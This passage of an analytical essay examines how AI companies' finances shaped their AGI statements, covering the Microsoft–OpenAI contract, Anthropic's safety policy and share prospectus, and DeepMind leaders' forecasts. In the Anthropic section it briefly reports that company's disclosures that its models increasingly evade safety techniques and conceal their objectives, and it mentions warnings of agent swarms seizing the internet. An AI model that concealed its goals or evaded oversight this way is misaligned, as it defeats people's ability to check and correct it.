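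AGI still mattered to the contract, though much less. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and would keep access to its confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the share at roughly 20%.

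On the revenue share alone, OpenAI still stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI. About $20 of every $100 it took in went to Microsoft. If the payments stopped, OpenAI would keep that $20, and Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would give it a claim on about $5.40 of it. Microsoft would therefore lose nearly $15 on balance, so it had a reason to prefer a later declaration.

But Microsoft also owned shares in OpenAI, and a verified claim to have built AGI might well have raised their price. A rise of 10% would have added $13.5 billion to the value of Microsoft's stake. Quartz (2026) reports that a Microsoft executive said at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in total revenue through the relationship. By late 2025, Microsoft might therefore have gained more from an early AGI declaration than from a late one, provided that investors believed the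 panel. An early declaration would also have lifted a limit on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology, though the companies had set that limit well above the size of the leading models at the time.

The panel addressed one of Microsoft's fears, reported by Fortune, that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. It could do nothing about a late declaration, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. Outsiders also couldn't check the panel's standards, because, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out, the companies named no members and gave no criteria or definition. The old $100 billion profit test had presumably lost its meaning, since the figure came from a cap on returns that OpenAI's conversion removed.

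### Replacing AGI with dates

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and planned to invest $50 billion. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the terms between them had not changed, including "the contractual definition of AGI", which they did not give. Declaring AGI early would still favour OpenAI on payments and exclusivity, as it had in October. But exclusivity had become more valuable to both OpenAI and Microsoft because another large company now wanted to sell OpenAI's technology.

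Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the terms after all. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, but OpenAI (2026) described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Because of that phrase, Willison thought the clause had ended, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reads it the same way.

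Under these terms, payments between the companies depend only on revenue, the cap and the date, not on whether anyone declares AGI. Microsoft still profits from AGI as a shareholder, and it also has a large interest in OpenAI's success as a cloud customer. Foley reports that Microsoft had a $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, 45% of it (about $280 billion) from OpenAI. OpenAI is more likely to pay that amount if it can sell its products everywhere.

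The amendment is also weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders were not confident in April 2026 that a panel would confirm AGI within a year. If they had been, they would have been agreeing to pay Microsoft for several years longer than they expected to under the old terms, which is expensive for a company short of cash. They may have doubted the technology or the panel. The evidence is weak because OpenAI got a cap on the payments and the freedom to sell through Amazon in return, and those may have been worth more than an early end to the payments. Its leaders could also have expected AGI soon and still preferred a fixed date, because the two companies couldn't agree on what AGI is.

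### What Nadella said, and why he might have said it

Nadella's remark that the real benchmark was 10% growth comes from *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview by the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. At the time, OpenAI's board still had the power to declare AGI. Just before the remark, Nadella said, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me." A self-claimed milestone was what threatened Microsoft, and his own test would have put the milestone a long way off. Patel calculated that 10% growth would mean about $10 trillion of extra output every year, a hundred times the entire profit figure in the contract.

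The contract gave Nadella a reason to say this, but he had others. He told Patel that corporate buyers always insist on several suppliers, so no single company would win the market for AI models. He was most confident about companies that run computing on a huge scale, because every model needs it. Microsoft rents out computing and sells office software, and it profits from heavy use of AI whoever makes the best model. A chief executive in that position would want people to watch usage and growth even if the OpenAI contract had never included a clause about AGI.

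Nadella also gave an argument that has nothing to do with Microsoft's revenue. Patel asked whether AI would ever automate all cognitive labour, and Nadella objected that cognitive labour keeps changing. If an AI agent sorts his email, he gets the harder job of reviewing the three drafts that matter, and when AI can do that too, there will be a third job. Patel replied that horses found no new kind of work when cars replaced them. Nadella didn't really answer this, and his argument needs an answer, because the third job helps people only if AI can't do it too. But he did accept that AI could probably automate today's knowledge work, so he was much more sceptical about the milestone than about the technology.

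### Nine days later

On 6 November 2025, nine days after the new agreement, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI business. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, report that the old deal had barred Microsoft from AGI research of its own and limited the size of the models it could train. (Ticong describes a narrower ban, on using OpenAI's research to build AGI.)

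While its contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from building AGI, Microsoft's chief executive called claims to have reached AGI nonsensical. Nine days after the restriction ended, the company set up a team to go further than AGI. The technology can't have changed much in that time, so Microsoft's public statements look strategic.

However, the restrictions in the old contract could explain the timing. Microsoft could hardly announce a team to do something it had promised not to do, so the announcement would have come soon after the new agreement whatever anyone at Microsoft believed. Suleyman also told Fortune that Microsoft had been working towards "self-sufficiency" in AI for about a year. That goal therefore predated the new agreement and may have been why Microsoft negotiated for the change. Fashion may also have influenced the team's name, since Meta had renamed its AI division Meta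 Superintelligence Labs in June.

Microsoft's language also changed less than its plans did. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and approvingly cited Nadella's 10% growth benchmark. He defined superintelligence in the usual way but mostly proposed building specialised systems with limited autonomy. His main example was a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, against about 20% for the best doctors. If such specialised systems count as superintelligence, Microsoft could reach it in medicine without ever reaching AGI, which would suit its business of selling to hospitals.

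He also wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people would keep control of a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. It was unusual for a Microsoft executive to publish this while launching such a project, but it did Microsoft little harm because he presented the company's own version as the safer kind.

The timing can't prove what Nadella believed in February 2025. He would have said much the same if he had thought AGI was a muddled idea, if he had been bargaining with OpenAI, or if he had only wanted customers to think about results. Private documents might help, but the 2023 memo is weak evidence of what Microsoft thought AGI would be worth. Although a sevenfold return seems modest for the most important invention in history, the cap limited what investors could earn.

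The companies' statements after each change are more informative. The Decoder noted that when Nadella and Altman appeared on a podcast together after the October agreement, they still had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it. By then a declaration of AGI could do Microsoft much less harm, so Nadella had less reason to keep up his doubts if they had been only a bargaining position. In April 2026, OpenAI lost its contractual reason to call AGI close, yet its claims about the research intern that September were not noticeably more cautious. The clause may have affected how each company used the word AGI in 2025, but it was probably not the main source of either company's expectations.

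## Anthropic: public warnings, business customers and a share prospectus

Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses. Its leaders warned of catastrophe when the company had almost no revenue, and they were still doing so in 2026 while they sold shares to the public. These warnings conflict with the prediction that its leaders would sound calmer than most because business customers want calm suppliers. The warnings are also unusually easy to compare with one another, because in October 2026 the company had to repeat some of them in a share prospectus, which investors can sue over.

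### Revenue, customers and computing bills

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its 2023 revenue was $41 million, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese business site's reading of the accounts. Revenue reached $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers who pay by usage accounted for about 83% of 2025 revenue, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, largely because it had focused on enterprise customers early.

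A bank that pays for Claude by usage will spend more once Claude can do a day's work instead of an hour's, and Anthropic won't have to persuade it to sign a new contract. Anthropic therefore profits from rapid progress even if its customers never think about AGI.

Anthropic spent more than ten times its revenue on computing in 2023, but only about half its revenue in early 2026. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after paying about $5 billion for short-term computing capacity, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's finding that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting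 adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation.

So Anthropic was not short of cash when it decided to list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long close readings of AI companies' documents, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It had promised to spend much more than that on computing, though. Rijo gives a total of $895.4 billion in early November, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. (Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion a week earlier and 虎嗅网 more than $530 billion, so they may have included different contracts.)

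Anthropic's computing commitments are good evidence that its leaders believe their own forecasts of what AI will be able to do, since hardly anyone would commit to that much computing if they expected progress to stall. The commitments don't show whether those leaders think AI is dangerous. Having $895 billion of computing to pay for also gives the company a strong reason to go on expecting rapid progress, whatever it first believed.

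### Warnings older than the revenue

Dario Amodei's best-known statement about AI's dangers is his 2023 estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's estimate also includes disasters that most people survive.

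He gave this probability in the year Anthropic took in $41 million, and reporters were still quoting it after revenue had grown several hundredfold. Selection predicts this, since the belief came first and the business grew around it. But the technology changed so much over that period that a probability that hardly moved looks more like an attitude than an estimate he kept updating.

The early warnings had commercial uses too. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with unusually little downside, because doing so distinguished it as the safety-conscious laboratory founded by people who had left OpenAI. That reputation also helped with hiring. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined in 2026 because of it, and later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.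 One can read his decision to join as marketing that worked on an employee, as an example of how a company fills up with people who already hold the belief, or as both.

A promise to stop would be better evidence of a company's beliefs than a stated probability, because stopping is expensive. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of danger for AI models and the safeguards each level would require. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause until they were. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of the policy, reports that employees told one longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The history also notes that the policy implied a pause but Anthropic never explicitly promised one, and that from the start a clause let the company revise its commitments if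 other developers refused to match them.

Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, which grades AI companies on how they manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Amodei described the benefits of AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* that same month. In January 2026 he published a long essay on the risks of AI, and the next month Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

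*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that Anthropic took every step at a higher valuation than the one before. This is true but weaker than it sounds, because the valuation climbed so steadily that a change made for any reason would have come at a new high. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists commitments that disappeared, including one to plan for pauses, and accuses Anthropic of removing them without saying so plainly. Its conclusion that the company's real mission is commercial goes further than its evidence, because someone who sincerely fears AI could also decide that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. The escape clause suggests that Anthropic held this view in 2023, when it had little revenue to protect.

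Still, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, much as OpenAI dropped its promise to stop competing with a safer project. Both companies kept making forecasts, which did not commit them to any action.

Anthropic did hurt its business by defending a different principle that same February. It refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay buying its products or to avoid them. It may not have expected such a severe response, and some customers and staff probably admired the refusal. Even so, a company that said only what suited its sales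 would probably have given way. The refusal is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes about AGI, because people can object to autonomous weapons without expecting machines to surpass humans.

### A paper on self-improving AI, and two share offerings

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Four days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had confidentially sent the regulator a draft prospectus. OpenAI and SpaceX had also filed by June, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That month Anthropic also published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro, co-founder Jack Clark and a large editorial team. They thought such improvement could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

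Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* summarises the evidence. In early 2024 Claude could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. This rose to around 90 minutes a year later and 12 hours the year after that. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months and called this faster than the earlier trend. The three figures alone don't show an acceleration, since they rise about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, although single figures for single models are a crude guide to a trend. The paper also reported that the average employee was producing eight times as much per day as in 2024, because AI did most of the execution.

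A blog called Rentier Digital reread the paper looking for sales material and found a good deal of it. In the blog's reading, every mention of Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, also served as a product demonstration. On one test of speeding up AI code, the model achieved a 52-fold improvement, while a skilled engineer would achieve a fourfold improvement in four to eight hours. In its first weeks of use in a security project, it found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The blogger thinks Anthropic considered carefully how to control the story while respecting its legal obligations, but does not accuse it of dishonesty. US law limits how far a company may promote its shares outside the prospectus during an offering, and a research paper about risk is much harder to object to than an advertisement.

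The observation is fair, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Anyone arguing that AI is close to improving itself has to describe how capable it is, so a sincere warning and a sales pitch would contain the same numbers. A warning that made the product less attractive would help tell them apart. For example, a chief security officer who may be impressed that Claude finds thousands of software flaws will be less pleased to hear that Anthropic can't reliably tell what Claude is aiming at. Anthropic wrote something close to that in its prospectus.

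### September 2026

By September, Anthropic staff were issuing warnings too. Coxon resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would turn this into a risk factor. The two men's statements are better evidence than Amodei's that people inside Anthropic sincerely hold these fears, since an employee who frightens investors weeks before a listing puts his colleagues' wealth at risk, and perhaps his own.

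Amodei published "We must pace the frontier" that month. He also warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet, as Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. This claim was much easier to check than the 10–25% figure because it had a timeframe. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company even if other companies don't, and will do the rest of the pacing only if the whole industry does.

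An industry-wide slowdown needn't hurt a company near the front. It would keep earning money from its existing models and spend less on training new ones, and no competitor could overtake it. The $895 billion of computing would be a problem if the slowdown lasted, though Anthropic could use much of that capacity to serve customers. Amodei's proposal would therefore cost Anthropic much less than the pause he had given up in February, and shareholders had little reason to fear it.

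Sam Altman also hinted at a pact among companies that September, and he postponed OpenAI's share offering, citing safety. Anthropic made its prospectus public six weeks later. If public fear about AI made it a bad time for OpenAI to sell shares, the same was true for Anthropic. The two companies made similar statements about danger but opposite decisions about their offerings, so something else probably explains the decisions. Anthropic's better finances are one possible explanation.

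### What investors can sue over

A prospectus, filed in the United States on Form S-1, describes what investors are buying. The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company has very few defences.

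Forecasts are a harder case, because a forecast can be honest and wrong. A 1995 law protects companies that already report to the regulator from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. The protection applies if the company includes meaningful warnings with a forecast, or if the person suing can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings. The usual justification is that a company selling shares to the public for the first time has a strong incentive to excite buyers, who can't check its forecasts against a public history of earlier forecasts and results.

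So Anthropic had to make its predictions in 2026 without that protection, though it still had others. Courts rarely punish vague optimism, and they consider specific warnings printed beside a forecast. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the Supreme Court also held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts that undercut its basis.

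The State of AI argues that the prospectus changed the status of Anthropic's warnings, turning low-risk branding into a legal representation of what managers thought could go wrong. That is partly right, but the liability is mostly for understating risks. When a share price collapses, investors sue over a danger the company left out, not one it listed that never materialised. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every risk they can think of, and a long list of dangers creates much less legal risk than it seems to. Optimistic claims and claims about past events carry the most legal risk.

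### Extreme or understated

Nolan called the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever from a company going public, and Mills (2026) made a similar judgement in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills gave the length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's filing.

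However, a long risk section is poor evidence that a company is alarmed. Mills's comparison also includes Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products aren't considered an existential risk, and its risk section ran to 50,400 words. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Most of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary matters such as keeping staff, finding enough computing power and dealing with regulators.

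In the cautious sentence that made headlines, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) gives the full sentence, which adds that this could happen if people developed and operated the systems without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic doesn't name who raised the concerns or state whether it shares them, although its chief executive had put the chance of a catastrophe as high as one in four.

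Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, that it treats the problem of making AI follow human intentions as mostly routine, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Anthropic's prospectus is extreme compared with other companies' prospectuses, which is how the reporters judged it, but mild compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere, which is how Mowshowitz judged it. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful here because it shows how the same company speaks to different audiences. Anthropic was milder about extinction with investors than Amodei had been with everyone else, much as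 Altman spoke differently to buyers of business software.

Anthropic wrote that "we believe" abundant AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. It presented this hope as its own view but attributed its worst fear to other people. The law may explain some of this difference. A statement that concerns exist is plainly true and needs no defence, but a company that gave its own probability of extinction would have to show a reasonable basis for the number. The forecast of AI's benefits also needs a basis, yet the lawyers allowed it, presumably because a court would see it as harmless optimism.

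Some of the prospectus's less famous passages are more candid. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and could undermine that work by misbehaving. It said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. ABC News quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights a warning that a flaw in one Claude model could pass into its successors and compound.

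*When AI builds itself* couldn't provide warnings of this kind. A general warning about AI can help sell Claude, because Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. But a hospital has no reason to be reassured when Anthropic reports that its own checks may be getting worse. The wish to sell Claude therefore explains Anthropic's speeches and essays better than it explains these passages. The legal duty to disclose explains the passages well enough, so they needn't show unusual honesty. They are still useful, because Anthropic disclosed facts to avoid liability that it would have left out of its marketing.

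The risk-factor format also distorts what Anthropic writes. Each risk factor has to explain how investors might lose money, so Anthropic describes machines taking harmful actions at scale and then notes that its business could suffer. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and he would like companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. This criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, because risk factors are required to cover the risks to investors, but it does explain why the filing is a poor source for the company's view of human survival.

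### Profit and danger from the same machine

In Mowshowitz's account, the core of the business plan in the filing is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. The company's future revenue depended on the same process that Favaro and Clark had warned about in June.

If the danger and the profit come from the same event, investors can take Anthropic's warning that it is near as good news. People who fear recursive self-improvement and people who hope to get rich from it will both want to know how close it is. A company can therefore issue such warnings without being brave or following a hidden strategy, although people usually assume that a warning must put investors off.

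Anthropic revised its share prospectus twice in fifteen days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that "we may not identify" a large acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, but that none of its current models had crossed it. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, and it deleted the sentence about current models.

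Anthropic may have made the first of these changes for legal reasons. US courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described something as only a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic's lawyers, or the regulator, may have noticed that the October wording did this. If so, the risk of being sued led Anthropic to make the filing more accurate within a week.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it did not think it was close to having. The other is for the pace of improvement to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before. This counts only if the new pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than more staff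 or computing, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, and in November it relied on expectation. The day before, it had published a safety report stating that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the safety report is about a single model and the November document is about where the company's research is heading. He also defends the use of forecasts, arguing that by the time test results show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast. METR, an independent evaluator that saw some of the confidential data, could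 not publish the forecasts either.

A Chinese technology site reported the 2 November version and noted the suspicion that a share filing is partly advertising, and that a company about to build self-improving AI would want people to know it (IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026)). Two details count against this. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and a company that wanted publicity would probably have made one. Meeting the threshold also creates work under the policy, including closer recording of what people and AI systems do inside the company, and reports that outsiders review. But much of the financial press was reading every amendment that fortnight, so Anthropic had little need for a press release. The demanding parts of the policy are also recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic states it "cannot commit to following" alone.

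Better information is a more plausible explanation for this announcement than for most of the statements in these cases. Anthropic's business model did not change between 26 October and 10 November, while its internal measurements and its expectations for the next models may well have. But it was also preparing to set a price for its shares, a significant commercial event.

### What the shares sold for

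Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it also proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a third more than the roughly $61 billion the original offer would have raised at the middle of its price range. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. By the time the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) reported, the banks had bought another 147 million shares, which brought the total raised to about $93.5 billion.

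Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) cites a CNBC valuation that includes all shares that could be issued. Investors had earlier been discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). The IPO was the largest in history, ahead of SpaceX's in June, Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*.

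Investors paid more than Anthropic had asked, despite 93 pages of risks, two months of public alarm amid resignations, and a chief executive calling for the industry to slow down. Axios had suggested in June that investors might value the shares less because Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, is a public benefit corporation. Perhaps they did, and would have paid even more for an ordinary company. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had given no warnings. But anyone who argues that the warnings were costly has to explain what they cost Anthropic, at least in this sale.

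The warnings did not necessarily raise the share price. Revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, which was reason enough to buy the shares. Investors may also have treated the talk of extinction as boilerplate, or ignored the risk because nobody would be left to profit from having priced it in.

Buyers also accepted very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. Outside shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but they can't vote the founders out. If Anthropic later decides that a safeguard is too expensive, the founders can't easily blame these shareholders.

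## Google DeepMind and Meta: AGI research paid for by advertising

Google and Meta both give consumers free services and charge advertisers to reach them. In the second quarter of 2025, advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion in revenue, according to Fortune (2025). Google also has a large cloud business, but profits from search advertising funded its AI research. Either company would survive if AGI never came. Yet their leaders disagreed about AGI for years, which they should not have done if a company's business model determined its leaders' beliefs.

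### A forecast older than DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Gizmodo. At the end of 2009, Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to be more precise, 2025 was still the most likely year, the average of his estimates was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He thought computers would soon be powerful enough, and that researchers would find the missing algorithms by developing the neural networks of the time and borrowing ideas from the brain.

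Holding this belief could damage a career. Legg said that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term "AGI" in their papers, in case colleagues took them for cranks. One reader, Carl Shulman, asked how he could be so confident when people with similar expertise disagreed. Legg answered that the very few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly the same estimates as his, but admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Within a year he had co-founded a company to build AGI. This looks like selection, since he held the belief before he had the business.

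In 2011 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster. He also called AI his number one risk for the century. He thought the chance of human extinction soon after people built it badly might be 5% or might be 50%. He expected AGI to be close once a machine could learn a wide range of games from what it saw and apply what it understood about one game to another. DeepMind later made its name with game-playing systems, so this belief seems to have shaped its research.

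The sale to Google greatly changed DeepMind's market position, because a start-up that had relied on investors now had a rich parent. Google's position changed in late 2022, when it declared a "code red" over ChatGPT's threat to its search business, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Legg did not change his date. After ChatGPT's release, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave even odds of AGI by 2028, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Around the end of 2025, he gave the same odds for what he now called "minimal AGI", as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

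Legg kept the same date for 14 years, which required more optimism than it might seem. Suppose that in 2011 his probability of AGI arriving by a given year rose evenly from 10% for 2018 to 50% for 2028. By the end of 2025, the years accounting for about 40 percentage points had passed without AGI. Only 10 of the remaining 60 points fell before the end of 2028, so without other news his odds for that date should have dropped to about one in six. To still say 50%, he must have seen much faster progress than he expected in 2011 or made the target easier.

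Either is possible. AI had advanced enormously, but minimal AGI only has to do the mental tasks that most people typically do. Legg expected "full AGI", which would also produce new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. His 2009 prediction was for "roughly human level AGI", which could mean minimal or full AGI.

### Hassabis brings his date closer

According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis long forecast that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, and he was still saying so in March 2025. His forecasts then shortened quickly. The 2026 figures below come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

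| When he spoke | Forecast | Dates this implies | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Catching up with OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | Losing the lead that Gemini 3 had won in late 2025 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 | Next large model late, senior researchers leaving |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | Under new leadership since August |

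Exactly how his forecast changed early in 2026 is uncertain. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'* that other outlets quoted longer forecasts from Davos and from a February summit in India. But there is little doubt that his forecast has shortened, and the far end of his range moved about 20 months closer in the four months after June.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and proposes an "Einstein test" for it. In Kanchwala's version, the system would learn only what people knew by 1911 and would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In 程's version, it would start from what people knew before 1901 and have to produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Either version sets a much higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI and is closer to his full AGI, which Legg's figures put at about 2031 to 2034. Two founders of the same laboratory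 therefore differ by several years. Part of the gap may exist because Legg spoke nearly a year earlier, but DeepMind has no single forecast to compare with Google's business.

Google's business model did not change in 2026, but the company fell behind its competitors. Gemini 3 had beaten every rival. Its planned successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, then missed several release dates. By August, Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an independent index that Nolan cites. A laboratory that is falling behind has a motive to call AGI distant, because that makes its rivals' lead seem less important. Hassabis dismissed the standard tests on which companies compete as narrow, but he still moved his predicted date for AGI closer.

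He may have learned from his rivals' models. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that significantly advanced the state of the art. Anyone forecasting AGI should take such advances into account, whichever company makes them. This explanation would also fit a shared institutional position.

A less flattering possibility is that Hassabis called AGI close to retain researchers and to explain his change of job. In one week in June, Google lost a co-leader of Gemini to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues were leaving for companies about to go public. Telling the remaining researchers that they were close to something historic could give them a reason to stay. On 5 August Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand", in a memo that Google published as *The next chapter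 of our AI momentum*. In the same memo he gave up running DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and said he wanted time for the big picture. The approach of AGI was a more dignified reason for the move than repeated missed deadlines. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thinks the change meant little because Koray Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day. If he is right, Hassabis had less to explain away. Hassabis's forecast also kept shortening after he left the job.

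Hassabis does run one business that relies on outside investors, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and 澎湃新闻 treats its progress as one basis for his shorter forecast. His hopes that AGI will cure diseases and answer basic questions in physics have little to do with search advertising, but the medical part suits Isomorphic well. Isomorphic's funding may encourage these hopes, but it can't have been their source, because 程 dates his plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else to DeepMind's first day, more than a decade before Isomorphic existed.

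### Two beliefs at Meta

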